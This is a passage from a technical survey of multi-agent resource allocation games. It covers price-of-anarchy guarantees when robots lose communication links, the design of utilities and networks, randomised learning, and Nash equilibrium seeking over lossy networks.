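The independence number also explains the formulas for blind and isolated agents. When $k$ agents are blind, none of them sees another, and no sighted agent can join their group because it sees them all. The independence number is therefore $k$, and the greedy guarantee is $1/(1+k)$. When the $k$ agents are isolated, one sighted agent can join the group, which raises the number to $k+1$ and lowers the guarantee to $1/(2+k)$, provided that at least two sighted agents remain. Equilibria under marginal contribution have the same guarantees, and in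 both settings the loss depends on how many agents can make the same choice without noticing.

The position of a missing link can also affect the guarantee. Suppose three agents choose in order. The first two can each cover either a common site or one of their own, and the third can cover only the common site. Each site is worth 1. If the second agent can't see the first, both may take the common site. The third then adds nothing, and the welfare is 1 out of a possible 3. If only the link between the last two agents is missing, no later agent can be left with nothing to add, and the guarantee stays at 1/2.

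With a limited number of links, the best networks for the greedy algorithm are separate cliques of nearly equal size, except when only one possible link is missing. For ten agents, 12 links are enough to form three cliques and guarantee 1/4, and 20 are enough to form two cliques and guarantee 1/3. The guarantee then stays at 1/3 until the 44th link raises it to 1/2. Communication beyond the full set of links helps little. Grimsman, Kirchner and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of Message Passing in Agent-Based Submodular Maximization*, also let agents pass along options that later agents can adopt, but for ten agents even unlimited passing raises the guarantee only from 0.50 to about 0.53.

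These figures are all worst cases, but the pattern of links also affects ordinary problems. Gharesifard and Smith simulated 50 agents that each chose one of three randomly placed disks to cover as much of a square as possible. For each of 100 random information graphs, they computed an upper limit on the greedy guarantee from the pattern of links alone. The rank correlation between this limit and the area the agents covered was 0.92.

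### Why the worst equilibria are fragile

Grimsman and colleagues also simulated log-linear learning in a game close to their worst case. Ten agents can all cover a central site worth 1. Nine are blind or isolated, and each also has its own site worth 0.95. The tenth can see, but its only alternative is worth 0.05. In the best joint action, the nine cover their own sites and the tenth covers the centre, for a welfare of 9.55.

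At very low temperatures, the nine agents crowd onto the central site. Average welfare is about 1.05 if they are blind, since the tenth agent sees them and covers its own site, and about 1.00 if they are isolated. As the temperature rises, the agents choose more randomly and welfare increases, because the equilibrium is among the worst joint actions in the game and almost any change improves on it. If each agent tossed a coin between its two sites, expected welfare would be about 5.3.

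This happens because the blind agents are nearly indifferent between sites. Each believes it earns 1 at the centre and could earn 0.95 elsewhere. If one of them moves, it expects to lose 0.05, but the welfare rises by 0.95 as long as at least one other agent stays at the centre. The two-robot trap at (X,Z) is harder to escape because the first robot to move lowers the welfare until the other responds.

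Seaton and Brown (2022), in *All Stable Equilibria Have Improved Performance Guarantees in Submodular Maximization*, prove that every game that attains the worst-case bound has this weakness. They define payoff stability, $S$, by adding up what the $k$ blind or isolated agents would lose, by their own calculations, if they switched to their actions in the best plan, and dividing by the equilibrium's welfare. $S$ lies between 0 and $k$. The guarantee becomes

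$$\frac{1}{2+k-S}$$

for all valid utility games. For marginal contribution it is $1/(1+k-S)$ or 1/2, whichever is lower. The proof follows the earlier one except at the last step. A blind agent's action in the best plan is worth what its chosen action is worth minus its loss from switching, so the $k$ extra shares shrink by $S$ in total.

With three blind agents, one sighted agent that can cover only the central site, and private sites worth 0.95, $S$ is 0.15. The equilibrium has welfare 1 and the best possible is 3.85, so the ratio is 0.26, which matches the formula for marginal contribution exactly. If the private sites were worth only 0.5, the blind agents would strongly prefer the centre, but their crowding there would lose less welfare. $S$ would be 1.5 and the ratio would rise to 0.40.

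Seaton and Brown also simulated ten blind agents and one sighted agent with $S=1$. They gave the blind agents several worthless extra options so that purely random play would not score well by chance. At very low temperatures, average welfare was about 10 percent of the best possible. It peaked at about 46 percent at a moderate temperature, then fell as the agents began to waste turns on the worthless options.

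The 2025 paper *Worst-case equilibria in networked resource allocation games rest on a knife-edge* extends the idea to networked games and counts the preferences of all agents, including those that can see the others. As *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* summarizes it, the guarantee improves as the agents' total preference for the equilibrium grows, and in a game that attains the worst-case bound, every agent is indifferent between its equilibrium action and its action in the best plan. The congestion-game paper proves the same indifference for agents that minimize travel costs, with or without tolls.

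Games that attain the bound exactly are knife-edge cases, but the guarantee changes smoothly with $S$, so an equilibrium can be almost as bad without depending on a tie. In the game with three blind agents, every site's value could change by 0.02 in either direction and the blind agents would still prefer the centre. Agents that always play best responses would stay there indefinitely. Fragility therefore helps only if something makes the agents move, such as the randomness in log-linear learning.

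*Toward Understanding the Value of Anarchy* (2026) examines how often such games arise, using 270,000 simulated problems with varying numbers of links missing from the information graph. In 10,618 of them (3.93 percent), welfare in the worst outcome was at most half the best possible, the level that marginal contribution guarantees when all links work. When each agent could reach only three resources, the average welfare of the worst equilibrium stayed nearly flat as links disappeared. It fell more when agents could reach more resources, but stayed above half the best possible. These results suggest that the worst-case bounds predict typical performance poorly. But the results depend on how the researchers generated the problems, and an engineer's sites and robots may be laid out less favorably.

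### A price of anarchy for any network

*Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) gives a method for computing the exact guarantee for any pattern of missing links. In its model, the welfare from a resource depends on the resource's value and on how many agents use it. An agent's utility depends on how many users it can see, including itself. The method covers only pure equilibria, in which no agent randomizes.

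It searches for the worst game directly. Only two actions per agent matter, the one in the worst equilibrium and the one in the best plan, so the search can ignore all the others. Multiplying every value by the same number changes nothing, so the equilibrium's welfare can be set to 1. What remains is

$$\frac{1}{\text{price of anarchy}} = \max\, W(a^{\text{opt}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad W(a^{\text{ne}}) = 1, \quad U_i(a^{\text{ne}}) \ge U_i(a^{\text{opt}}_i, a^{\text{ne}}_{-i}) \ \text{for every agent } i$$

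where the search runs over all possible resources and values. Resources with the same pattern of users in the equilibrium and in the best plan can be merged into one unknown total value. The problem then becomes a linear program, a type of optimization that computers solve routinely.

The program's size depends on how varied the agents' views are. The program can treat agents as one class if they see the same teammates and are seen by the same teammates. With 2 blind agents and 13 that see everyone, it has 5,440 constraints. If all 15 agents had different views, it would have more than a billion.

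For set-cover games, in which a resource counts once however many agents use it, Singh and Brown also derive formulas by hand. With all links working, the best utilities guarantee about 63% of the maximum welfare. If even one link is missing, no choice of utilities in their model can guarantee more than 50%. Suppose robot 2 can cover only site A, robot 1 can cover A or B, and both sites are worth 1. If robot 1 can't see robot 2, any utility gives it the same payoff at both sites, so staying at A is an equilibrium, with a welfare of 1 instead of 2.

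Marginal contribution guarantees only 1/2 even when all agents see each other, and it keeps that guarantee as long as at least one agent in every pair sees the other. Six robots could therefore lose 15 of their 30 one-way links, one from each pair, without changing the guarantee. The single one-way failure that ruins the staircase game does not affect it.

When $k$ agents are fully blind or isolated, Singh and Brown prove that no utilities in their model can guarantee more than $1/(1+k)$ in set-cover games, except when no agent can see any other, where the guarantee is $1/n$. Marginal contribution is therefore the best choice if at least one of the $k$ agents is blind. If all $k$ are isolated, marginal contribution guarantees only $1/(2+k)$, and the result leaves open whether another design could do better.

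The guarantee is better when a team splits into groups whose members can still communicate with each other, as robots on either side of a rockfall might. The bound then depends on the number of groups, not the number of robots. With marginal contribution, twenty robots in two groups keep a guarantee of at least 1/3, compared with 1/20 if every robot were on its own.

Blindness also does less harm when a second robot at a site still adds value. Suppose a site with $j$ robots is worth $j^{0.75}$. Fifteen blind robots crowding onto one site then produce a welfare of about 7.6, roughly half of the 15 they would produce if each took a different, equally good site. In a set-cover game, they would produce one fifteenth of the welfare possible. Singh and Brown likewise find numerically that, with this growth rate, the guarantee stays above one half even when every agent is blind.

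For tasks with increasing returns, by contrast, the number of missing links does not affect the best achievable guarantee. If $w(j)$ is the value that $j$ agents produce at a resource, with $w(1)=1$, that guarantee is $n/w(n)$ for every network. Agents can achieve it with utilities that ignore everyone else. However, the guarantee can be very low even with perfect communication. Suppose that ten robots produce 100 by working together at one site and 1 each by working apart. Even if they can all see one another, no robot gains by moving to the shared site alone, because it would still produce only 1 there. All ten may therefore stay apart, with a welfare of 10 instead of 100.

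All the results for irregular networks are limited because the price of anarchy describes only equilibria, and some networks produce games without any pure equilibrium. An equilibrium always exists when every agent is blind, isolated or able to see all but the isolated agents, but it is not guaranteed for other patterns. Suppose that robot 1 sees only robot 2, robot 2 sees only robot 3, and robot 3 sees only robot 1. Each can cover a shared site worth 2 or a private site worth 1, with marginal-contribution utilities. A robot then does better at the shared site exactly when the robot it sees is elsewhere. The three robots can't all satisfy this rule, so at least one can always do better by moving.

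One agent in every pair sees the other in this ring, so the guarantee of 1/2 formally applies, but it covers only equilibria and this game has none. The robots still do well if they start with one robot at the shared site and take turns making best responses, as the welfare then alternates between 4, the best possible, and 3. To cover such networks in general, Singh and Brown suggest studying the long-run behaviour of learning rules instead of equilibria.

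## Choosing utilities, links and randomness with failures in mind

The guarantees for resource allocation so far bound the performance lost to a fault when the utilities and the network are given. A designer can also prepare for faults by giving agents a rule for repairing their own utilities, choosing which links to build or protect, and adding some randomness to the agents' choices. How well this works depends on what the designer knows in advance, which is very little when the robots are meant for an unmapped mine.

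### Repairing a utility after a link fails

An agent that loses a link can no longer evaluate its utility function. In *Robust Networked Multiagent Optimization* (2023), Brown, Seaton and Marden look for rules that each agent can use to replace the function on its own. An agent knows its original utility and which agents it can observe, but not the others' utilities or which links they have lost. The candidate rules are the evaluators from the staircase game, each of which turns a list of possible payoffs into one proxy payoff. Every agent's original utility is the welfare $W$.

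Giving every agent $W$ seemed to help earlier, because the best joint action stayed an equilibrium after the loss of one link if the affected agent used the maximum evaluator. But that result assumes that the agent knows which actions the unseen agent can take. Offline, the designer may have only a longer list of actions that the unseen agent might be able to take, and this is enough to remove the protection. Suppose robot 1 can bring a battery or a lamp to a site, and robot 2 might be able to drill, film or do both. The welfare is:

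| | Robot 2 drills | Robot 2 films |
|---|---|---|
| Robot 1 brings the battery | 1 | 0 |
| Robot 1 brings the lamp | 0.01 | 1.01 |

If robot 1 can't see robot 2, its payoff could be 0 or 1 for the battery and 0.01 or 1.01 for the lamp, so every acceptable evaluator ranks the lamp higher. If robot 2 has only a drill, the welfare is then 0.01. With a working link, robot 1 would have brought the battery and the welfare would have been 1.

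Brown, Seaton and Marden prove that no acceptable evaluator prevents such losses in general. As with the staircase game, this holds even if the unseen agent has very little influence and the designer picks the evaluator after seeing the whole game. The proof relies on both kinds of uncertainty. If the agents knew one another's actual options, each could compute the best joint action and play its part.

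Brown and Marden (2019) found in *On The Feasibility Of Local Utility Redesign For Multiagent Optimization* that local repair guarantees nothing in general, and concluded that such systems may need central coordination of any redesign. Central coordination is hard after a communication failure because the coordinator has to reach the agents over the remaining links.

Submodular welfare again gives a better result. The repair rule is the minimum evaluator, which scores an action by its lowest possible payoff. Covering more never lowers the welfare, so this payoff occurs when every unseen agent is absent, and the rule amounts to the familiar assumption that unseen agents have opted out. With marginal-contribution utilities, the same assumption corresponded to the maximum, because an agent contributes most when the others are absent. Both versions lead to the same choices, so a robot needs only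 the local information that marginal contribution requires.

With this rule, every equilibrium has at least

$$\frac{1}{2+\delta}$$

of the best possible welfare. To find $\delta$, draw an arrow for each missing link and count the fewest agents whose removal leaves no closed loop of arrows. For $k$ blind agents $\delta$ is $k-1$, and for $k$ isolated agents it is $k$ as long as someone can still see, which gives the earlier bounds of $1/(1+k)$ and $1/(2+k)$.

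Loops matter because the proof bounds the sum of the agents' utilities. If the missing links form no loop, the agents can be ordered so that each sees everyone before it. Each agent's utility is then at most the welfare it adds to the agents before it, so the utilities sum to at most the total welfare, and Vetta's guarantee of one half still holds. Each agent removed to break a loop can add the equilibrium's full welfare to the bound once more, as a blind agent did before.

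A loop requires at least two missing links, so losing only one link never lowers the guarantee. With $m$ missing links, the guarantee is at least $1/(2+\lfloor m/2 \rfloor)$, but this bound can be far below the actual guarantee. In the earlier case of six robots that lose 15 links, the bound is only 1/9, but the guarantee is still 1/2 if the missing links form no loop.

The theorem also covers equilibria in which agents randomize, and every game with finitely many actions has at least one equilibrium when randomizing is allowed. It therefore applies to the ring of three robots, which has no equilibrium without randomizing. For this ring, $\delta$ is 1 and the guarantee is 1/3. In the ring's only equilibrium, each robot goes to the shared site half the time, and the expected welfare is 3.25 out of a possible 4.

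The choice between the minimum and the maximum evaluator is less obvious. In the two-robot game without links, the maximum gives a welfare of 5, as before, and the minimum gives only 3. But the maximum relies on each robot knowing what the other can reach. If robot 1 knows only that robot 2 might reach any of the three sites, X and Y both get a proxy payoff of 5, and robot 1 may join robot 2 at X.

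Ties like this can do much more damage. In an example from the 2023 paper, site B is worth 1 and sites A and C are worth 0.1 each. Robot 1 can cover A or B, robot 2 can cover B or C, and neither sees the other. Under the maximum, each robot assumes that the other will make the choice that best complements its own, so both its options look equally good. The robots may then go to A and C, for a welfare of 0.2 when 1.1 is possible. Under the minimum, both go to B, for a welfare of 1.

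Brown, Seaton and Marden also compared the two evaluators on 1,200 random site-covering problems. Each problem had five agents, and each agent could cover three of eight sites. They removed links one at a time until only two of the 20 remained, and computed the worst equilibrium at each stage. On average the minimum did better at every stage, and its advantage was largest when few links were left. At that point, the worst equilibrium under the minimum was often as good as the best equilibrium with all links working. Under the maximum this rarely or never happened, and welfare sometimes fell to zero. Whether some other evaluator beats the minimum remains an open question.

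The designer can make this kind of repair without a map of the network or a forecast of which links will fail, provided that the welfare function has diminishing returns and each agent can tell which other agents it has lost contact with.

### Computing utilities in advance

A designer who knows more can try to choose better utilities from the start. Singh and colleagues set an agent's utility from a resource to the resource's value times $f(j)$, where $j$ is the number of users the agent can see there, including itself. In a set-cover game, marginal contribution has $f(1)=1$ and $f(j)=0$ for $j>1$, while equal share has $f(j)=1/j$. The designer looks for the $f$ with the best price of anarchy.

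When all the agents see one another, this is the linear program

$$\min_{f,\,\mu}\ \mu \quad \text{subject to} \quad w(b+x) + a\,f(a+x) - b\,f(a+x+1) \;\le\; \mu\, w(a+x)$$

Here $w(j)$ is the value that $j$ agents produce at a resource worth 1. The constraint must hold for all possible values of $a$, $b$ and $x$, which are the numbers of agents that use a resource only in the equilibrium, only in the best plan, and in both. The first term is the resource's output in the best plan, and the right-hand side is $\mu$ times its output in the equilibrium. The two middle terms compare what agents earn by staying with what they would earn by switching. At an equilibrium nobody gains by switching, so these terms sum to at least zero over all resources. The best plan's welfare is therefore at most $\mu$ times the equilibrium's, and the price of anarchy is $1/\mu$.

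If agents have different views, each group with the same view gets its own $f$, and its members count only the users they can see. In the program for the price of anarchy, an unknown weight multiplies each $f$. The weight and $f$ appear only as a product, so treating that product as a single unknown keeps the design problem linear.

For two agents in a set-cover game, the calculation is short. With $f(1)=1$, the constraints that matter are $2-f(2)\le\mu$ and $1+f(2)\le\mu$. The best choice is $f(2)=1/2$, which is equal share, and it guarantees 2/3. Marginal contribution guarantees 1/2. In the two-robot game, equal share removes the trap at (X,Z), because robot 2 now prefers half of X, worth 1.5, to all of Z. Robot 1 then leaves for Y. However, equal share can do worse after a fault:

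| Working links | Welfare with equal share | Welfare with marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 5 | 4 or 5 |
| Only from robot 1 to robot 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Only from robot 2 to robot 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 |

In the second row, robot 1 is blind and goes to X. Robot 2 then covers Z if it uses the marginal contribution utility, but under equal share it still goes to X, because half of X's value is more than the value of Z.

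To optimize $f$ for a particular network, the designer has to know the number of agents, the function $w$ and which links will work. Singh and colleagues therefore tested what happens when the designer wrongly assumes that every link works. They used 15 agents and $w(j)=\sqrt{j}$, and varied the number of blind or isolated agents from none to all. The agents kept the utilities designed for full information and counted only the users they could still see. The resulting guarantee stayed close to the best that any utilities could achieve for the actual network. Singh and colleagues suggest using the full-information design when the future network is uncertain.

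This is a numerical result for one welfare function, and the paper leaves a proof to later work. The square root also makes overlap less wasteful, because a second agent at a site still adds 41 percent of what the first produced. In set-cover games, a second agent adds nothing, and the full-information design loses more. For three robots, the program gives $f(1)=1$, $f(2)=3/7$ and $f(3)=2/7$, with a guarantee of 7/11, or about 64 percent. In one example, robot 1 is blind and can cover A or B, both worth 1. Robot 2 can cover A or C, where C is worth 2/7, and robot 3 can cover only A. If all three are at A, robot 1 values A and B equally, and robot 2 gets 2/7 whether it stays or moves to C. This is therefore an equilibrium, and its welfare is 1 out of a possible 16/7, or about 44 percent.

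Marginal contribution guarantees 50 percent for three robots, whether or not one of them is blind. The better design for a set-cover task therefore depends on how often the designer expects faults.

### Choosing which links to keep

In the two-robot game, a single missing link led to a welfare of 4 or 5 depending on its direction, and keeping both links still allowed the worse equilibrium. Collins and colleagues turn this observation into a method. They study set-cover games in which each agent covers one site, has a marginal-contribution utility and treats unseen agents as absent. The method starts from a strict equilibrium $a^*$ of the game with all links working, meaning that any agent would lose by moving, and finds the smallest network that preserves it. It makes two assumptions:

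- Some joint action puts every agent at a different site.
- No agent can choose between two sites of equal value.

Together these ensure that a strict equilibrium exists. The algorithm then checks each ordered pair of agents and applies one rule, where $\mathcal{A}_i$ is the set of sites that agent $i$ can cover and $v$ is a site's value:

$$\text{keep the link from } j \text{ to } i \quad \text{if} \quad a_j^* \in \mathcal{A}_i \ \text{ and } \ v(a_j^*) > v(a_i^*)$$

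In other words, agent $i$ needs to hear from agent $j$ only if $j$ occupies a site that $i$ could cover and would prefer to its own. Collins and colleagues prove four guarantees for the resulting network:

1. The chosen $a^*$ is its only equilibrium.
2. Its price of anarchy is at least as high as with all links working.
3. If any of its links is missing, $a^*$ is no longer an equilibrium, whatever other links exist.
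4. If the designer adds links to it, $a^*$ remains a strict equilibrium.

The two-robot game satisfies both assumptions. We choose $a^*$ = (Y,X), which has welfare 5. Robot 2 is at X, which robot 1 could cover and would prefer to Y, so we keep the link from robot 2 to robot 1. Robot 1 is at Y, which robot 2 can't reach, so we remove the link from robot 1 to robot 2. This leaves (Y,X) as the only equilibrium.

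The algorithm preserves whichever strict equilibrium it is given, even a poor one. Starting from (X,Z), it keeps only the link from robot 1 to robot 2, and the robots always end with a welfare of 4. But under the two assumptions, the best joint action is always a strict equilibrium, and known methods can find it efficiently. A designer who starts from that action gets a network with a price of anarchy of 1 for that game.

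The method works because information flows in one direction, from agents at more valuable sites to agents at less valuable ones. The agent at the most valuable site needs no incoming links, the next needs at most one, the one after that at most two, and so on. A team of $n$ agents therefore never needs more than half of its possible links, and the network has no loops that could keep the agents moving forever.

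The paper's four-agent example shows that losing one link in such a network can lower welfare. The sites are worth 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and every agent can reach every site, except that agent 4 can't reach the 0.8 site. The algorithm keeps five of the twelve possible links, and the agents cover all four sites, for a welfare of 3. Without the link from agent 1 to agent 2, both of them go to the 0.9 site, the other two agents take the 0.8 and 0.7 sites, and the welfare falls to 2.4.

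The harmful extra link mentioned earlier comes from this example. If agent 2 can also see agent 3, the two may swap sites, with agent 3 taking 0.8 and agent 2 taking 0.7. Agent 4 can't see agent 2, so it assumes 0.7 is free and goes there too. The welfare is again 2.4. The fourth guarantee preserves the good equilibrium when links are added, but it doesn't prevent new equilibria from appearing.

The third and fourth guarantees also help a designer who can't control the network. If the links that survive a failure include the minimal network of some strict equilibrium, the agents have an equilibrium in which no two cover the same site. If the surviving links include no such network, any equilibrium has at least two agents at the same site, and there may be none. In the two-robot game, either link alone is a minimal network, so the robots have an equilibrium without overlap unless both links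 fail.

Collins and colleagues also give a fast way to find a strict equilibrium. Two rounds of best responses lead to an ordinary equilibrium. If two agents share a site, one of them can move to another agent's site, the displaced agent can move to a third agent's site, and so on until someone reaches an empty site. A standard shortest-path search finds such a chain, and repeating the search eventually puts every agent at a different site. For 1,000 agents with 11 options each, the calculation takes milliseconds on a desktop computer.

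The main weakness of this approach is that the designer must know every site, every agent's reach and the ranking of the sites' values. A designer with all this information could compute the best joint action and assign the sites directly. The method is therefore most useful for planning a real network, for example to decide which radio relays to reinforce, or for recomputing the important links once the robots have mapped the area. A network built for one map still works if the values change but their ranking doesn't, although the equilibrium it preserves may no longer be the best one. In the two-robot game, the link from robot 2 to robot 1 is the one to keep as long as Y is worth more than Z, but the designer needs a map to know whether it is.

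### One temperature for working and failed links

Randomness requires no extra links, and it breaks up the crowds that blind agents form at a site. But it also makes agents leave good sites when communication works. Hill and colleagues consider an operator who has to set one temperature for log-linear learning in advance and can't change it when the links fail. All agents have marginal-contribution utilities, and they all see one another until a failure leaves them all blind.

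Their first theorem, mentioned earlier, holds for any one set-cover game in which each agent covers one site. For any $\eta > 0$, there are a temperature $\tau > 0$ and a number $\delta > 0$ (unrelated to the $\delta$ for missing links) such that the long-run average welfare, as a fraction of the best possible, satisfies

$$\text{all links working} \ge 1-\eta, \qquad \text{no links working} \ge \delta$$

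The first part follows from how log-linear learning behaves at low temperatures. The second holds because even blind agents sometimes choose the best joint action at any positive temperature. The second part is a very weak guarantee, since $\delta$ can be tiny and blind agents that never randomize already achieve at least $1/n$ of the best possible welfare. How much randomness helps depends on the game.

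The paper's main example has 100 agents. One can cover only a central site worth 1. Each of the other 99 can cover the centre, a site of its own worth 0.75, another worth 0.25, or any of 25 nearly worthless sites, each worth 0.01. Hill and colleagues report that a temperature of 0.107 lowers welfare by about 3 percent in normal operation and raises it by about 10 percent under failure. The log-linear formula gives the following averages, as percentages of the best possible welfare:

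| Temperature | All links working | No links working |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 100 | 1 |
| 0.107 | 97 | 10 |
| 0.15 | 83 | 17 |
| 0.25 | 44 | 22 |

A little randomness here lowers welfare only slightly when communication works and multiplies it by more than seven when communication fails, though the agents still get only 10 percent of the possible welfare under failure. More randomness soon lowers welfare a lot when communication works, and the blind agents don't get much above 22 percent at any temperature.

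Separate randomized algorithms do far better when communication fails. According to Hill and colleagues, they can guarantee an expected welfare of about 63 percent of the best possible without any communication. Similarly, a large team choosing at random among as many equally good sites as it has members would cover about 63 percent of them. But these algorithms use only the sites' values, not the agents' utilities, so their guarantee doesn't improve when the links work. An operator who can't switch methods has to choose between this moderate guarantee in both conditions and log-linear learning, which does very well when the links work but often badly when they fail.

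Even if the temperature is set separately for each game, there is still no positive lower bound on the blind agents' welfare that holds for all games. The second theorem covers any rule for choosing the temperature, however much information about the game it uses. The proof takes games like the one above and adds an increasing number of nearly worthless sites. If the rule keeps the temperature above some fixed level, the agents spend almost all their time at these sites. Lowering the temperature towards zero to prevent this makes them crowd into the centre.

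Hill and colleagues illustrate both failures with 100 agents. One rule sets the temperature to the value of an agent's own best site, excluding the centre. If that value is 0.8 and the other private site is worth 0.2, welfare without links falls from 19 percent of the best possible to 5 percent as the number of worthless sites per agent rises from 10 to 100. The other rule divides the same value by a logarithm of the number of options. If both private sites are worth 0.5, welfare falls from about 14 percent to 4 percent.

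These results suggest that the options a designer gives each agent matter as much as the temperature. If the 99 agents in the main example ignored their worthless sites and chose at random among the other three, they would reach 45 percent of the best possible welfare without any links. To exclude sites in advance, the designer needs a rough idea of how valuable a worthwhile site is, but not a full map.

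The agents could also change the temperature themselves. In the main example, they could use a temperature near zero while the links work and about 0.25 when the links fail. This would give almost 100 percent in normal operation and 22 percent under failure, both better than with the single temperature of 0.107. But each agent would need to distinguish a failed link from a teammate with nothing to report. Regular status messages would make that easier, provided the network can carry them.

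## Reaching an equilibrium over a network that drops or delays messages

The agents in the games above chose from a short list of options, and an agent that lost a link could not get the missing information from another agent. Many devices instead adjust a continuous quantity, such as a position or a charging rate, over many rounds, and their neighbours can relay information from other devices. A robot that can't hear a distant teammate may still learn that teammate's position from a robot between them. A missing link then does less harm, as long as the information arrives by another route before it is too old to use.

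Control engineers call this setting partial-decision information. *Robust Data-Driven Nash Equilibrium Seeking under Partial-Decision Information* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a setting where an agent does not have direct access to all the other agents' decisions, so it keeps an estimate of each one and updates these estimates by communicating with its neighbours. The goal is to reach a Nash equilibrium, and the field is called Nash equilibrium seeking. Whether the equilibrium is good for the group depends on the utilities. Agents in this literature usually minimize a cost $J_i$, which is a utility with its sign reversed.

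### Averaging estimates and following the gradient

Bianchi and Grammatico (2020), in *Fully distributed Nash equilibrium seeking over time-varying communication networks*, give a simple version with two operations per round. Each agent first averages its list of estimates with its neighbours' lists. It then moves its own action a small step in the direction that lowers its own cost, treating the averaged estimates as true:

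$$\hat z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, z_j, \qquad x_i^{+} = \mathrm{proj}\big(\hat z_{i,i} - \alpha \nabla_{x_i} J_i(\hat z_i)\big), \qquad z_{i,j}^{+} = \hat z_{i,j} \ \text{ for } j \neq i$$

Here $z_i$ is agent $i$'s list, in which $z_{i,j}$ is its estimate of agent $j$'s action and $z_{i,i}$ is its own true action $x_i$. The weight $w_{ij}$ is zero if agent $i$ can't receive messages from agent $j$, and $\alpha$ is the step size. A plus sign marks the next round's value, and "proj" moves the result back into the agent's allowed range if it falls outside.

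For example, suppose two robots work in a straight tunnel, at sites 0 and 9 metres from the entrance. Each wants to stay close to its own site and to the other robot:

$$J_1 = x_1^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2, \qquad J_2 = (x_2 - 9)^2 + (x_1 - x_2)^2$$

A robot's best response is the midpoint between its site and the other robot, so if one robot moves by a metre, the other's best response shifts by half a metre. The only equilibrium has robot 1 at 3 metres and robot 2 at 6.

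Convergence proofs usually rest on four conditions, two of which concern the pseudo-gradient $F(x)$. This lists the slope of each agent's cost with respect to its own action, and for the robots it is $(4x_1 - 2x_2,\; 4x_2 - 2x_1 - 18)$. It must be strongly monotone, meaning that for some $\mu > 0$ and any two joint actions $x$ and $y$,

$$(F(x) - F(y))^{\top}(x - y) \ge \mu \|x - y\|^2$$

This condition makes the equilibrium unique and makes the agents' combined gradients point towards it. Without it, the agents can keep adjusting to each other without converging. For example, if agent 1 minimizes $x_1x_2$ and agent 2 minimizes $-x_1x_2$, simultaneous gradient steps spiral away from the equilibrium at zero.

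The pseudo-gradient $F$ must also be Lipschitz continuous, which means that $F$ changes by at most $\ell_0$ times the distance the joint action moves. A small error in an estimate then causes only a small error in the gradient.

The third condition is that the step size $\alpha$ is small enough. If the tunnel robots could see each other directly, each round would multiply the two components of their error by $1-2\alpha$ and $1-6\alpha$, and with $\alpha$ above 1/3 they would overshoot further each round. At $\alpha = 1/4$, the gradient step is exactly the best response, and the error halves every round.

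The last condition is that the network is connected, so that information about each agent's action eventually reaches all the others. Bianchi and Grammatico also require balanced weights, meaning that the weights an agent gives sum to 1 and so do the weights it receives.

Estimation slows the robots down even if every message arrives. When robot 1 moves, robot 2's list still has robot 1's old position, and the next average, with equal weights, pulls robot 1 halfway back. With $\alpha = 1/4$, the error is multiplied by 0.75 each round instead of 0.5. A larger step would make up for this with two robots, but the step size is more limited in larger networks because the agents compute their gradients from different estimates. Their combined steps may not point towards the equilibrium, even in a strongly monotone game. The averaging therefore has to remove disagreement faster than the agents'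 moves create it.

The theorem in Bianchi and Grammatico expresses this balance through a small matrix:

$$M = \begin{bmatrix} 1 - \dfrac{\alpha\,(2\mu - \alpha\,\ell_0^2)}{N} & c\,\bar\sigma \\ c\,\bar\sigma & (1+\alpha\ell)^2\,\bar\sigma^2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad c = \frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}\,\big(\ell + \ell_0 + \alpha\,\ell\,\ell_0\big)$$

$N$ is the number of agents, $\bar\sigma$ is the largest share of the disagreement that can remain after one round of averaging, and $\ell$ is the Lipschitz constant when each agent uses its own estimates. The top-left entry of $M$ describes the error of the average estimate, the bottom-right entry describes the disagreement, and the other two describe how each affects the other. If the largest eigenvalue $\rho$ of $M$ is below 1, the total error is multiplied by at most $\sqrt\rho$ each round.

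Adding agents slows the guaranteed convergence but does not change the safe step. With $\mu = 1$, $\ell = \ell_0 = 2$, $\bar\sigma = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.05$, the theorem guarantees a thousandfold reduction in error within about 1,900 rounds for 10 agents and about 18,600 for 100.

### Messages that go missing at random

Random losses do surprisingly little damage in the tunnel. Suppose that the robots rely on direct reports, play best responses, and use the last report whenever a new one fails to arrive. If the channel loses each report independently with probability $p$, the average error eventually shrinks by a factor of $(1+p)/2$ per round:

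| Loss rate | Error factor per round | Rounds for a thousandfold reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | about 10 |
| 20% | 0.60 | about 14 |
| 50% | 0.75 | about 24 |
| 90% | 0.95 | about 135 |

Lost packets delay the robots but don't change where they end up, because the tunnel game has only one equilibrium. In the site-covering game, a lost packet could leave the robots stuck at a worse equilibrium.

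Lost messages disrupt averaging more easily because it needs balanced weights. If all links work in both directions, each robot can give each neighbour a weight of $1/(1+d)$, where $d$ is the larger of the two robots' neighbour counts, and keep the remaining weight for itself. Neighbours only have to tell each other how many neighbours they have. But if robot 1's message arrives and robot 2's reply doesn't, robot 2 averages and robot 1 doesn't, so the weights are no longer balanced. The robots can't reliably prevent this by agreeing on which exchanges succeeded, for the same reason that the two generals can't agree to attack.

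Unbalanced weights don't move the equilibrium, because once every list contains the equilibrium actions, any average of the lists does too. But the convergence proof no longer applies. Bianchi and Grammatico (2020), in *Nash equilibrium seeking under partial-decision information over directed communication networks*, prove convergence with unbalanced weights for agents that know how strongly each agent influences the network's long-run average and also know a constant related to the network's connectivity. Agents that don't know the network in advance can compute the influences as they go, but their steps must then shrink towards zero.

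In a gossip algorithm, typically one agent wakes at a time and exchanges information with one random neighbour, so no round depends on every link. Salehisadaghiani and Pavel (2016), in *Distributed Nash Equilibrium Seeking By Gossip in Games on Graphs*, prove that a method of this kind, in which agents exchange only the actions that affect their costs, converges to an equilibrium with probability 1. Estimates spread faster the further the second-largest eigenvalue of the expected communication matrix is below 1. If a fifth of exchanges fail at random and both agents skip a failed exchange, the eigenvalue's distance below 1 shrinks by a fifth, and spreading takes about 25 percent longer.

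This method also uses shrinking steps, which make the proofs easier because the actions eventually change slowly enough for the estimates to catch up over almost any network. However, convergence can be extremely slow. In the tunnel with perfect links, a fixed step of 1/4 reduces the error a thousandfold in 10 rounds, while steps of 1/4, 1/8, 1/12 and so on take about 318,000. A better sequence would need far fewer rounds, but with steps of this kind the error generally falls only as a power of the number of rounds, rather than exponentially as it does with a fixed step.

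### Networks that are connected only over time

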